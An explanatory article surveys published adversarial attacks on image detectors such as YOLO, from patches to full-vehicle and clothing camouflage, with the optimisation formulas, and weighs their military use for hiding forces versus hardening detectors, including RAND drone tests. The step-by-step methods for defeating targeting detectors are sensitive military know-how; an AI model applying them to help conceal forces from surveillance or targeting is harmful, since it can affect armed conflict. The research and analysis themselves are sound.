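# Published adversarial attacks on vision systems and what rival militaries learn from them

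## What are adversarial attacks on vision systems, and why do they interest rival militaries?

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to an image, or to an object in front of a camera, that makes image-recognition software give a wrong answer. Computer scientists have published methods for such attacks, often with code, since 2013. Rival militaries use the same kind of software to find each other's vehicles, aircraft and people.

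### How a detector turns an image into a report

An object detector is a program that marks where objects are in an image, names each one and gives it a confidence score. Many of the published attacks target YOLO, a family of detectors named after the paper that introduced it, *You Only Look Once* (2015). YOLO is a neural network, so its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training on labelled pictures. The network divides an image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts several candidate boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a score for how likely the box is to hold an object of any kind. For each class it was trained to recognise, such as aeroplane or truck, it also predicts the probability that an object in that cell, if there is one, belongs to that class. Multiplying a box's object score by a class probability gives the box's confidence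 for that class.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how YOLOv2 divides an image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and predicts five candidate boxes for each cell. An aerial photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would produce 5,120 boxes, nearly all around empty ground. The detector removes those with a confidence below a threshold set by the user. If the threshold is 0.4, a box with an object score of 0.9 and an aeroplane probability of 0.8 appears on the screen, because its confidence is the product of the two, 0.72. A box with a confidence of 0.39 is removed without the user knowing. An attacker can therefore hide an aeroplane by lowering its confidence below the threshold.

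Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), a team from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities, showed the effect in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*. When they covered parts of several jet fighters in an aerial image with squares of random noise, the detector still reported all but one of the jets, with scores from 0.45 to 0.78. With computed patterns instead, nearly all the scores dropped to between 0.01 and 0.04, the highest was 0.14, and the detector reported no jets. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would recover the jet at 0.14, but catching the others would take a threshold close to zero, which would produce many false detections. The team added the patterns digitally and had not yet tested one on a real aircraft.

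At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the percentage of real objects that it reports, and its precision is the percentage of its reports that are right. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes both across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over the object classes.

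In the Dutch experiments, a small patch of noise on each aeroplane left average precision at 94.0 percent, while a computed patch of the same size lowered it to 37.8 percent. Thys and colleagues, who wanted to hide people, measured recall at a threshold of 0.4. It fell from 100 percent to 26 percent with their best patch, but only to 87 percent with random noise. In both studies the score on unaltered images is perfect by construction, because the researchers treated the detector's own output on those images as the truth. The figures therefore measure how much a patch worsens a detector's output, regardless of how accurate the detector was originally.

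### The terms

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make software err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, yet a well-known network of the time labelled a whole set of them as ostriches.

An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern that has the same effect but doesn't need to be subtle. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues put a sticker on a table beside a banana, and the software's classification changed from "banana" with 97 percent confidence to "toaster" with 99 percent. *Adversarial camouflage* covers most or all of an object so it works from many angles. Universal Physical Camouflage, a method covered in the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), comes close to this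 by using separate patterns for a person's face, arms and legs.

In a *physical-world attack*, the attacker changes the object in front of the camera rather than the image file. For example, researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. For military purposes, this kind of attack matters most. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an enemy who could alter the image files would already be inside the other side's network and could do more damage there.

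In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the target detector completely. Thys and colleagues had all of YOLOv2's weights and used them to adjust their patch. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has no access to the target. Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a commercial phone app they had not designed it for, and it had some effect, but only when it took up a large part of the picture. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "black-box" more broadly to include attackers who can submit images to the target and see its answers. A pattern *transfers* when it is computed on one detector and also works against a different one. Thys and colleagues' patch transferred poorly from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different design.

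### What armed forces use detectors for

One military use of vision systems is sorting drone and satellite imagery, because there is far more of it than analysts can watch. Adhikari and colleagues describe a routine in which the detector goes through the footage first and an operator then confirms or rejects each box it draws. The operator can reject a false alarm, but an aeroplane the detector misses never reaches the operator, so a garish pattern that any person would notice might still hide it. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, doubted that a military would accept anything so conspicuous. They designed a less visible patch and tested it digitally on five photographs. Whether a conspicuous patch is practical depends on how often a person looks at the images in which the detector found nothing.

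The best-known sorting system is the American Maven, which combines drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports. The US Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. That figure covers the whole system, not just its image detectors, but at that pace nobody can spend much time on frames where the detectors have drawn no box.

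Detectors also guide drones in the last seconds of flight, when jamming or terrain can cut the link to the operator, leaving no one to correct the detector. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both fly AI-powered drones. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator needed"), by Мартищенко of Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian user says the software picks out a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square, even when the person cannot yet see it. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), an investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, describes Russian drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep steering after the link is lost.

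An enemy can capture a detector that flies into its territory. Comiter (2019) warned in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that captured equipment would expose the models on board. In August 2026, Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators had found object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage, unencrypted and still readable. If the model's weights are also readable, an adversary can design attacks using the model's internals (white-box attacks) instead of working without access to them (black-box attacks).

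### Two sides and two uses

The *searching side* is the force that runs the detector to find targets, and the *hiding side* is the force whose vehicles, people or ships are the targets. In Zhang and colleagues' study, "Blue" looks for a valuable asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and "Red" tries to make Blue's software miss it. Red could also put out decoys to swamp Blue with false alarms, much as the Allies set up inflatable tanks in 1944 for German reconnaissance planes to photograph. Comiter treats that case as the ancestor of attacks on military AI. The comparison fits decoys better than patches because an inflatable tank has to look like a tank. A patch disrupts the detector's calculations, so it need not resemble anything, and it doesn't affect a human observer's judgement.

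A published attack has two uses. In the *evasion use*, the hiding side can print the pattern, or compute its own by the same method, to defeat an opponent's detector. In the *hardening use*, the searching side can try the attack on its own detector, see where it fails, and retrain it on the altered images with their correct labels. According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks mainly for testing, since an attacker with full knowledge of a system is the worst case. Adhikari and colleagues pursued both uses. While working out how to hide aeroplanes, they were also building a tool that flags suspected patches for an operator and uses the operator's verdicts to harden the detector.

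Every large military searches for other countries' equipment while hiding its own. The United States runs Maven over other countries' territory and has aircraft parked in the open that other countries would like to find. Russian and Ukrainian units hunt each other's vehicles with drones every day and have to conceal their own. Zhang and colleagues observe that the United States and its adversaries are both investing heavily in military AI. They advise the Defense Department to follow the academic literature on attacks for what it means "for both itself and its adversaries". A general staff on either side therefore has reason to pass a new paper on patches to both the people who paint its vehicles and the people who train its detectors.

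An "attack" on a detector usually protects the attacker's own forces. A ground crew that lays a patch on a parked jet is attacking a piece of software, and if the patch works, it saves the jet. The usual terms therefore mislead in arguments about publication, where evading a detector counts as the offensive use and hardening one counts as the defensive use. Wise and Plested, in a single sentence, describe the patch as both an attack on an adversary's detector and a "passive defence". Comiter makes a similar point about civilians who live under automated surveillance, for whom such an attack is a form of protection.

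Defending a vision system against a published attack can also make it better at targeting. Suppose that country A publishes an adversarial patch and country B trains its detector on it. B's engineers will say that they have defended their system, but the detector now also finds A's vehicles when A tries to hide them. If it steers a drone, the drone will hit more of those vehicles. People in computer security often argue for publishing attacks so that everyone can fix their systems. Publishers there seldom mind if a stranger's software becomes safer, but they may mind a great deal when the software belongs to a rival army.

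### A short history, 2013 to 2020

The detectors described here have long had successors. NIST traces the idea of adversarial attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. The modern field began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and a group led by Battista Biggio independently found ways to compute adversarial examples from a model's internals. Szegedy and colleagues also discovered transfer, meaning that examples computed against one model can fool another. They altered images of handwritten digits to fool each of six small models, then tested them on the other five, which misclassified between 2 and 87 percent of them, depending on the pair.

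They also took an early step toward using adversarial examples to harden networks. When they mixed these examples into the training of one network, its error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2 percent, from about 1.6 percent with a standard method. They did not present this gain as proof of resistance to attack. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published a much faster way to make adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and used it to train a better network.

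All of these attacks altered image files. Physical versions followed, such as printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. In 2017, Brown and colleagues introduced a patch, a sticker that did not depend on the scene, lighting or camera angle, so one person could compute it and others could use it without any skill. Brown and colleagues noted that attackers could share such a patch online, and they printed a copy in their appendix and invited readers to try it.

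The software in those tests gave one label to a whole picture. Detectors are harder to attack because an attacker has to suppress many overlapping boxes at different scales. Liu and colleagues made an early patch that cut the mean average precision of the YOLO detector from 65.70 percent to 0.02 percent. Adhikari and colleagues point out that this patch was a block of altered pixels in the corner of the image file, with colour values that might not be possible in a real photograph. In 2019 Thys and colleagues hid people from a detector with a printed square about 40 centimetres across. Others had already designed patterns that made a classifier mistake a naval vessel for a civilian one. The Dutch work of 2020 was, as far as its authors knew, the first to use patches against detection from the air. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning on a single preprint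 server between 2021 and July 2024.

### Which effect dominates?

Any army can read those papers and use them both to hide its forces from detectors and to improve its own detectors. For a country whose researchers publish, the important question is whether open research on attacks does more to help forces hide or to help detectors find them.

How useful published attacks are to a rival military depends on a few facts that experiments and wars can settle. A pattern can help it evade detection only if the pattern works in different weather, at different distances and from odd angles, and against a detector its makers have never had access to. Known patterns can help it harden its own detectors only if training against them gives some protection against unpublished ones. Usefulness also depends on how quickly the searching side responds. Zhang and colleagues think that side can often update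 its model easily once it has noticed a particular attack, and they estimate that delivering the update takes hours. They write that the time it takes to notice depends on luck and on how often somebody checks.

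## How do the published attacks work?

Nearly all the published attacks use the same procedure, which resembles training a detector. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers on a fixed set of pictures are right. An attacker instead leaves the weights alone and changes part of the picture until the answers are wrong.

### The basic procedure

An attacker trying to hide from a detector seldom has a copy of it, so it first develops the attack on a substitute whose weights anyone can download. Researchers often choose an old one. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, computed their pattern on YOLOv3, a 2018 version of YOLO, because earlier papers had done the same. Their copy had been trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

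The attacker then writes a loss, a formula whose value falls as the detector's confidence in the object falls. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one. For each image, it selects the detector's box that overlaps most with the box the vehicle really occupies. The loss is the sum of the selected boxes' confidences for the correct class over a batch of images. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

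The third step is to find out how each point in the pattern affects the loss. A detector is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, so the computer can use the chain rule from calculus to find the effect of every point in a single pass backwards through the chain. The list of these effects is called the gradient. Testing the points one at a time, by making each slightly redder and running the detector again, would take many thousands of runs.

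The computer then moves every colour value a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t - \eta \, \nabla_T L$$

Here $T_t$ is the pattern after $t$ rounds, $\nabla_T L$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose one point has a red value of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, its entry in the gradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01. More red would raise the detector's confidence, so the computer lowers the value by 0.01 × 0.5, to 0.595. It adjusts every point this way, runs the detector on the new pattern and repeats. Lou and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds. Liang and colleagues went through 20,000 simulated images three times on a single data-centre graphics card, at about 0.14 seconds a round. Computing a pattern therefore costs little by the standards of a defence ministry.

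### Averaging over many views

A pattern computed on one photograph fits that photograph. In the field, the camera may be high or low, near or far, and the light changes by the hour. The standard remedy is *expectation over transformation*: the computer draws viewing conditions at random in each round and minimises the average loss over them. With two common additions, the problem is

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,L\big(F(R(T,c)+B),\,y\big)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,L_{\text{print}}(T) \;+\; \beta\,L_{\text{smooth}}(T)$$

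Here $c$ is one set of conditions (camera height, direction, distance and lighting) drawn from the range $C$. $R(T,c)$ is how the object looks with pattern $T$ under those conditions, $B$ is the background, $F$ is the stand-in detector and $y$ is the correct answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the draws.

The two added terms keep the pattern fit for printing. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, ordinary adversarial patches are optimised with one term that penalises invalid colours and another that smooths the pattern. The colour term usually measures each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. The smoothness term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, because a distant camera would blur fine speckle into a single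 tone. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much attack strength the designer gives up for each. Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch for hiding people included both terms.

To see what averaging does, suppose the detector reports a vehicle when its confidence is at least 0.5, and a drone may photograph the vehicle from three directions.

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Views in which the detector reports the vehicle |
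|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |

An attacker who worked only from view 1 would choose A over B, and the detector would then find the vehicle from the other two directions. Averaging over the views ranks B above A, and the detector never reports B. But averaging also ranks C above B, although the detector reports C in view 3, because very low confidences in the other two views offset the high one. The loss keeps falling as a confidence drops from 0.4 to 0.1, but that drop doesn't help hide the vehicle, because 0.4 is already below the threshold.

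### From flat patches to whole vehicles

A flat patch works only while the camera can see it. To cover a whole vehicle, the attacker needs to know how a painted surface looks from every side, and 3D graphics can calculate that. The vehicle becomes a mesh, a surface built from small polygons, and the paint becomes a texture, a flat image that wraps around the mesh. For any camera position, a program called a renderer works out which point of the texture belongs at each pixel and copies its colour there. Liang and colleagues then place the rendered vehicle on a background:

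$$I = S \cdot I_{\text{vehicle}} + (1-S)\cdot I_{\text{background}}$$

$S$ is 1 at the pixels that the vehicle covers and 0 elsewhere. The finished image $I$ goes into the detector.

An ordinary renderer produces a picture but no gradient, so early researchers needed a workaround. Some trained a second neural network to imitate the renderer and took the gradient from that. Others used a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates patterns and keeps those with the best scores. Later groups used differentiable renderers, which are written so that the chain rule also applies to the rendering step. A computer can then trace a fall in the detector's confidence back to a particular spot on the left door.

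Most of these experiments target an ordinary car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Liang and colleagues, for example, painted a virtual Audi.

### Distances and angles that pull the pattern apart

Liang and colleagues found two ways the standard procedure wastes effort, the first of which depends on the car's distance. When the car is close, it fills many pixels, so the renderer samples its texture densely, most points receive a gradient, and the pattern changes in solid areas. When the car is far away, it fills few pixels and most points receive no gradient, so the pattern changes only in scattered dots. Their correction copies each sampled point's gradient to nearby unsampled points on the surface. It works only over a short radius, because copying too far applies changes to parts of the car where they don't belong.

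The second problem is the angle between gradients. Two similar views produce nearly the same gradient, so the computer counts it twice, while two different views can produce gradients that partly cancel. Suppose a pattern has only two adjustable points, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the view where the attack is doing worst and (−0.5, 1) for another view. Their sum is (0.5, 1), so the worst view loses half of its change. Liang and colleagues sort the views from worst to best and remove from each gradient any part that lies along the earlier ones. The second gradient becomes (0, 1) and the sum becomes (1, 1), so the worst view gets its full change and the other view gets less.

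YOLOv3 detected the unpainted car with an average precision of 90.2 percent across camera elevations from 0 to 60 degrees. The new camouflage lowered this to 2.2 percent. Five earlier camouflages, tested the same way, left it between 13.2 and 86.8 percent, so an odd paint job alone does not hide a car. Most of the improvement came from the correction for distance. The score was 11.8 percent with neither correction, 3.5 percent with only the distance correction, and 8.6 percent with only the angle correction.

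The camouflage did worst at ground level, where the detector's average precision was still 12.5 percent. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which carry no pattern and give the detector a strong cue. At camera elevations of 15 degrees and above, average precision was zero, which would suit a force hiding from drones. But the simulated camera was never more than 15 metres from the car, and they note that the pattern's detail fades with distance.

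### Changing light and the worst view

Paint also looks different at noon, at dusk and in fog, and most simulators used for these attacks model lighting crudely or not at all. Lou and colleagues addressed this by using relightable Gaussian splatting, a newer way of modelling objects.

Ordinary Gaussian splatting rebuilds an object from photographs as a cloud of soft ellipsoids. The computer adjusts each ellipsoid's position, shape, opacity and colour until the cloud, drawn from the same camera positions, matches the photographs. It can then draw the object quickly from new positions, and the drawing process is differentiable. An attacker can therefore work from photographs of a real vehicle instead of a driving-simulator model.

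This ordinary version has a serious defect for camouflage: an ellipsoid's stored colour varies with the viewing direction and includes the light in the original photographs. During the attack, the computer may therefore make one spot on a door a different colour from the left than from the right, which no paint can do. The relightable version stores the surface's own colour, called albedo, separately from the light. It also records how rough and how metallic the surface is and which way it faces, and it calculates the illumination from a map of the surroundings. The attack changes only the albedo, so it produces a single paint pattern that the computer can test under many lighting conditions. A second network alters the background to match the light on the vehicle.

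Lou and colleagues also replaced plain averaging. They mapped the failures of three earlier methods and found that all three failed at similar angles, which they attribute to the vehicle's shape and its unpainted parts. Their program keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination of angle, distance and light, and chooses combination $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

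The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice leans towards the hard cases. Pattern C in the table above had confidences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With a temperature of 0.2, the program would pick the bad third view 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent under plain averaging.

They show that choosing views this way amounts to minimising $\tau \log \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is the loss in view $i$. This quantity is never smaller than the loss in the worst view, so lowering it also pushes down the worst case. Pattern B scores 0.62 on this measure and pattern C scores 0.81, so B correctly ranks as the better pattern. The equivalence is exact only if the difficulty scores equal the current losses. The program uses running averages of past losses, so in practice the equivalence is approximate.

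In CARLA, the camouflage cut YOLOv3's average precision from 52.5 to 2.3 percent. The mean across six detectors, including five not used to compute the pattern, fell from 61.3 to 6.8 percent. The team's earlier method, which used Gaussian splatting without relighting, cut average precision to 3.2 percent on YOLOv3 but only to 15.7 percent across the six, so the new parts mainly improved the attack on the other five detectors.

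Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even with the same detector and simulator. Three of Lou's co-authors had also worked on the gradient-calibration paper, and the new study retested that method. Its camouflage had reduced YOLOv3's score to 2.2 percent in the original test, but only to 12.1 percent in the new one. The new test included darkness, distances up to 20 metres and cameras directly overhead, and YOLOv3 often missed even the unpainted car. The new study's rankings of rival methods should also be treated with some caution, because two of its tables assign several of the rivals' YOLOv3 scores to different methods.

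### Making the pattern look natural

Strong attacks usually look strange. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers rated how natural various camouflages looked on a car. A pattern that matched the background averaged 6.3, a 2022 camouflage that covered the whole car to defeat detectors averaged 3.1, and an older one averaged 1.6. An analyst who glanced at a picture of a car with one of the low-rated patterns would probably look again.

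*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) works in two stages. It first computes a texture that blends into a scene, to deceive the eye, and then alters parts of that texture to deceive the detector. Xie and colleagues keep this order but change the target of the second stage. They reason that all detectors, whatever their design, have to focus on the object, so they attack DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, instead of a particular detector. They optimize the pattern to shift the network's attention from the vehicle to the background, with penalties if the pattern drifts far from the blended version, becomes too rough or looks unnatural.

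The researchers trained a small network to judge naturalness automatically, using 5,000 ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. When GPT-4o was given step-by-step instructions and examples, its ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the volunteers'. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation was calculated from the average scores of only seven camouflages.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses real photographs and an image generator instead of a 3D model. The team, which includes researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, trains the generator to repaint only the vehicle, keeping its shape and shading. One version makes the vehicle look like the ground immediately around it. Another makes it look like something that belongs in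 the scene, so a car in a car park might be given the texture of trees. A second round of training adds a loss that falls as the detector comes to classify the vehicle as background. After that the generator can produce a new camouflage in seven or eight seconds without further optimisation.

The team tested the first version on aerial photographs from New Zealand, with each pixel covering 12.5 centimetres of ground. They had trained a generator against each of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the newer ViTDet. The first version lowered average precision from 98.3 to 18.3 percent on Faster R-CNN and from 97.8 to 13.7 percent on ViTDet. The second version lowered it to 27.5 percent on Faster R-CNN and 11.1 percent on ViTDet.

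These numbers come from an easier test than the simulator scores, because each photograph gets its own pattern, made for one view, while in the simulator one coat of paint has to work in every picture. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint, and that a moving vehicle would need constant repainting to match its surroundings. They also asked people which of three methods best matched the reference scenery, and people chose theirs 53 percent of the time for the first version and 85 percent for the second. The question was about style, so the results don't measure whether people would overlook the vehicle.

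### Starting from an army's own colours

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from the Fraunhofer group, fixes the colours in advance, using palettes from existing camouflage designs, and lets the computer change only the shapes. Most other methods let every pixel take any colour and then penalise unsuitable ones.

A Voronoi diagram starts with a set of points, called seeds, on a surface. Each pixel takes the colour of its nearest seed, so the surface breaks up into angular patches that resemble the splinter camouflage some armies wear. The computer can change the pattern only by moving the seeds. With 256 seeds, it has 512 numbers to adjust, compared with nearly 200,000 if it could set every pixel freely in a pattern of the same size.

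Sharp borders would block the gradient, because moving a seed very slightly would leave almost every pixel as it was. The method therefore blends the colours a little, with weights

$$w_i(p) = \frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}$$

where $d_i(p)$ is the distance from pixel $p$ to seed $i$. When $\tau$ is small, the nearest seed has almost all the weight and the patches look solid, yet pixels near a border still change smoothly as a seed moves.

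The group computed its patterns on YOLOv10b, a small and fast detector, and put them on the clothes of computer-generated people. As a control, it dressed the same people in random Voronoi patterns of the same colours. This makes the experiment unusually clean, because it separates the effect of the computed shapes from the effect of wearing splinter camouflage. The best result came from a night palette, where average precision was 70 percent with the random pattern and 26 percent with the computed one. With the other four palettes, it fell from around 60 percent to between 26 and 29 percent. This version of average precision requires closer-fitting boxes than the one in the vehicle papers.

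The same kind of pattern had little effect as a square pasted onto a person, where the best palette lowered the score only from 45 to 39 percent. Colour also mattered. When the group kept the shapes but changed the palette, most of the effect disappeared, and even a single colour could be changed only within limits. An army could not recolour a woodland pattern for the desert and expect it to work, and fading or dirt might weaken it too. The experiments were entirely digital, and the group does not claim that the patterns hide a real soldier.

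### Clothing for the view from a drone

People are harder to camouflage than vehicles because their bodies bend and their clothes fold. Viewing them from a drone adds changes in height and light. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *VFACamou* for this case. They render a moving 3D human body in the patterned clothes, estimate the light from the background picture and apply it to the body. In each round, they vary the camera direction and the person's size in the image.

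They also use a different loss. A detector whose confidence has dropped may still draw a box neatly around the person, and that box gives the position away. Their loss looks at the boxes labelled "person" whose confidence is above the threshold, and takes the largest overlap between any of them and the real person:

$$L = \max_i \big[\, \text{IoU}_i \cdot \mathbb{1}(c_i > \tau_{\text{conf}}) \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{class}_i = \text{person}) \,\big]$$

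Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, and $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ is the threshold. The loss is zero if no confident box touches the person, or if every confident box touching the person has another label. Another term measures the distance from the nearest colour in a military set that includes jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. A separate term keeps local contrast close to a level typical of military patterns.

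In digital tests, patterns computed on the same detector they were tested against hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 93 percent of cases and from YOLOv8 in 67 percent. The best of the earlier methods reached 43 and 58 percent. When Yan and colleagues trained the pattern without the size changes, success against Faster R-CNN dropped to 59 percent, which suggests that a pattern made for one altitude would do poorly at others.

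The training covered a narrower range of angles than the purpose implies. The camera was always between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, roughly the view from a drone flying low and some way off. The training included nothing like the view from directly above a soldier, which is mostly head and shoulders.

### Camouflage that changes with its surroundings

All of these patterns are fixed once they are on the vehicle or the cloth. On 26 October 2026, a paper in *Nature Communications* by researchers at Tsinghua University and Peking University described CephCam, a system whose pattern can still change. It copies the octopus and the cuttlefish, which change colour to suit the sea floor. *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* ("Invisible to humans and to AI"; Antipov, 2026) summarised the paper the next day on the Russian site SecurityLab.

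Cameras on the object pick out the main colours around it. A program computes a pattern that matches the background and lowers the chance of detection, and OLED screens on the object's surface display it. When the surroundings change, the program can compute a new pattern. *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* had already included a version that recomputed the pattern for each scene in 2022, but it existed only as rendered images.

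The Chinese team first tested CephCam on pictures of cars in six settings, including forest, desert, snow and city, with 1,000 images for each. Copying the background's colours helped hide a car from people but did not reliably hide it from detectors. CephCam made detection harder than the rival methods did and still matched the scenery. In a separate experiment, 112 volunteers searched landscapes for the cars, which is a better test of concealment than asking people which pattern looks more natural. They took longer and found fewer cars with CephCam patterns than with the strongest alternatives.

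The team used seven detectors, three of them versions of YOLO. A pattern computed on one detector worked less well on others, so the researchers computed it against several at once. The loss therefore averages over detectors as well as views.

They then fitted three screens to a 1:12 model of a Land Rover. The model carries its own computing module, but the heavy calculations run on an outside server with ten graphics cards. A full-sized vehicle built this way would depend on a data link in the field, which an enemy could jam.

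## How well do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

Most of the scores so far come from simulators or from patterns pasted into image files. In 2022 the RAND Corporation published a test in which a drone filmed a real vehicle with printed patches, and the patches were far less effective than they had been in computer tests.

### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the drone recorded 22 sequences, most of them from 400 feet. The sun produced glare on the Jeep, the Jeep's wheels threw up dust, and trees sometimes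 hid part of the vehicle.

The RAND report covers three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained on satellite images, one on photographs taken from aircraft, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. None had a class for Jeeps, and Hartnett and colleagues did not tune any of them to the site. They thought this realistic, since many users will run a detector in places unlike those in its training pictures. Without patches, all three drew a box around the Jeep in most frames, although the satellite version often labelled it a building.

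In this white-box test, the team computed the patches from the detectors' own weights and training pictures. The method had already worked with printed patches, and the team varied the patches' size, rotation and brightness during the computation. When the team added the patches digitally to pictures from the training collections, mean average precision fell to nearly zero for all three detectors.

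When filmed from a drone at about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped the detectors from drawing a correct box around the Jeep. In the example frames, the detectors marked it as two objects. Average precision can count that as a miss because neither box fits, but a drone that steered towards either box would still reach the Jeep. Above that height, the patches had no effect because the camera could no longer distinguish the pattern clearly.

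Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", which is harsher than the RAND report's account of the same trial. The drone shot most of the footage from well above 100 feet, which may explain the difference. Hartnett and colleagues also warn that they judged some results by eye and did not vary the settings systematically. The RAND report gives no detection rates for the filmed patches, so the 100-foot limit is a rough observation from one vehicle at one site. A larger patch or a sharper camera would change that limit.

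Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects threaten the US Defense Department less than the academic papers imply. Distance is one reason. The hiding side also can't choose the angle or magnification of the enemy's camera, would need patterns that work in many kinds of terrain, and often has cheaper ways to hide. The searching side can examine each picture at several magnifications and compare it with radar, which a printed pattern doesn't fool. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers showed only the best examples. They acknowledge that the risk could grow as methods improve.

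### Distance and pixels

The effect of distance follows from simple geometry. The number of pixels across a patch is

$$n = \frac{f\,s}{d}$$

where $s$ is the width of the patch, $d$ is its distance from the camera and $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a camera much like that of a common small drone, with a focal length of about 711 pixels. Their decals were two metres wide. The table applies the formula to that camera, with a car 4.5 metres long for comparison.

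| Distance | Pixels across the decal | Pixels along the car |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 71 | 160 |
| 30 m | 47 | 107 |
| 60 m | 24 | 53 |
| 120 m | 12 | 27 |
| 1,000 m | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The computed pattern was 256 points wide. At 120 metres, each image pixel blends a strip more than 20 points across, so most of the pattern blurs into an average colour. The car is still 27 pixels long, which may be enough for a detector trained on small objects to find it.

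Shrestha and colleagues measured the decline with distance in simulation. They attacked a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and had full access to it. With the camera looking almost straight down, the decal hid the vehicle in 69 percent of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres and 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. This steep decline is consistent with RAND's observations in the desert, although the exact distances depend on the decal and the camera.

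A longer lens makes up for distance, so the number of pixels covering the target matters more than how far away it is. Zhang and colleagues compared their trial with an aircraft at 25,000 feet, looking at a target about 250 kilometres away. They estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such ranges, which would limit the method to targets that seldom move. They did not publish a calculation for that size, and a powerful enough lens would resolve a smaller patch. But the searching side chooses the lens, and it does best with the lowest magnification at which its detector can still find the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues recommend training a detector to work at that magnification.

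### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a patch which nearly always works would still fail against video. Suppose it fools the detector in 99 percent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The average wait for a detection is then

$$\frac{1}{30 \times (1-0.99)} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

They think good software could join these occasional detections into an accurate track of the vehicle. They add in a note that the figure assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a miss in one frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next. On that assumption, the chance of staying hidden for 30 seconds is 0.99 to the power of 900, or about one in 8,500.

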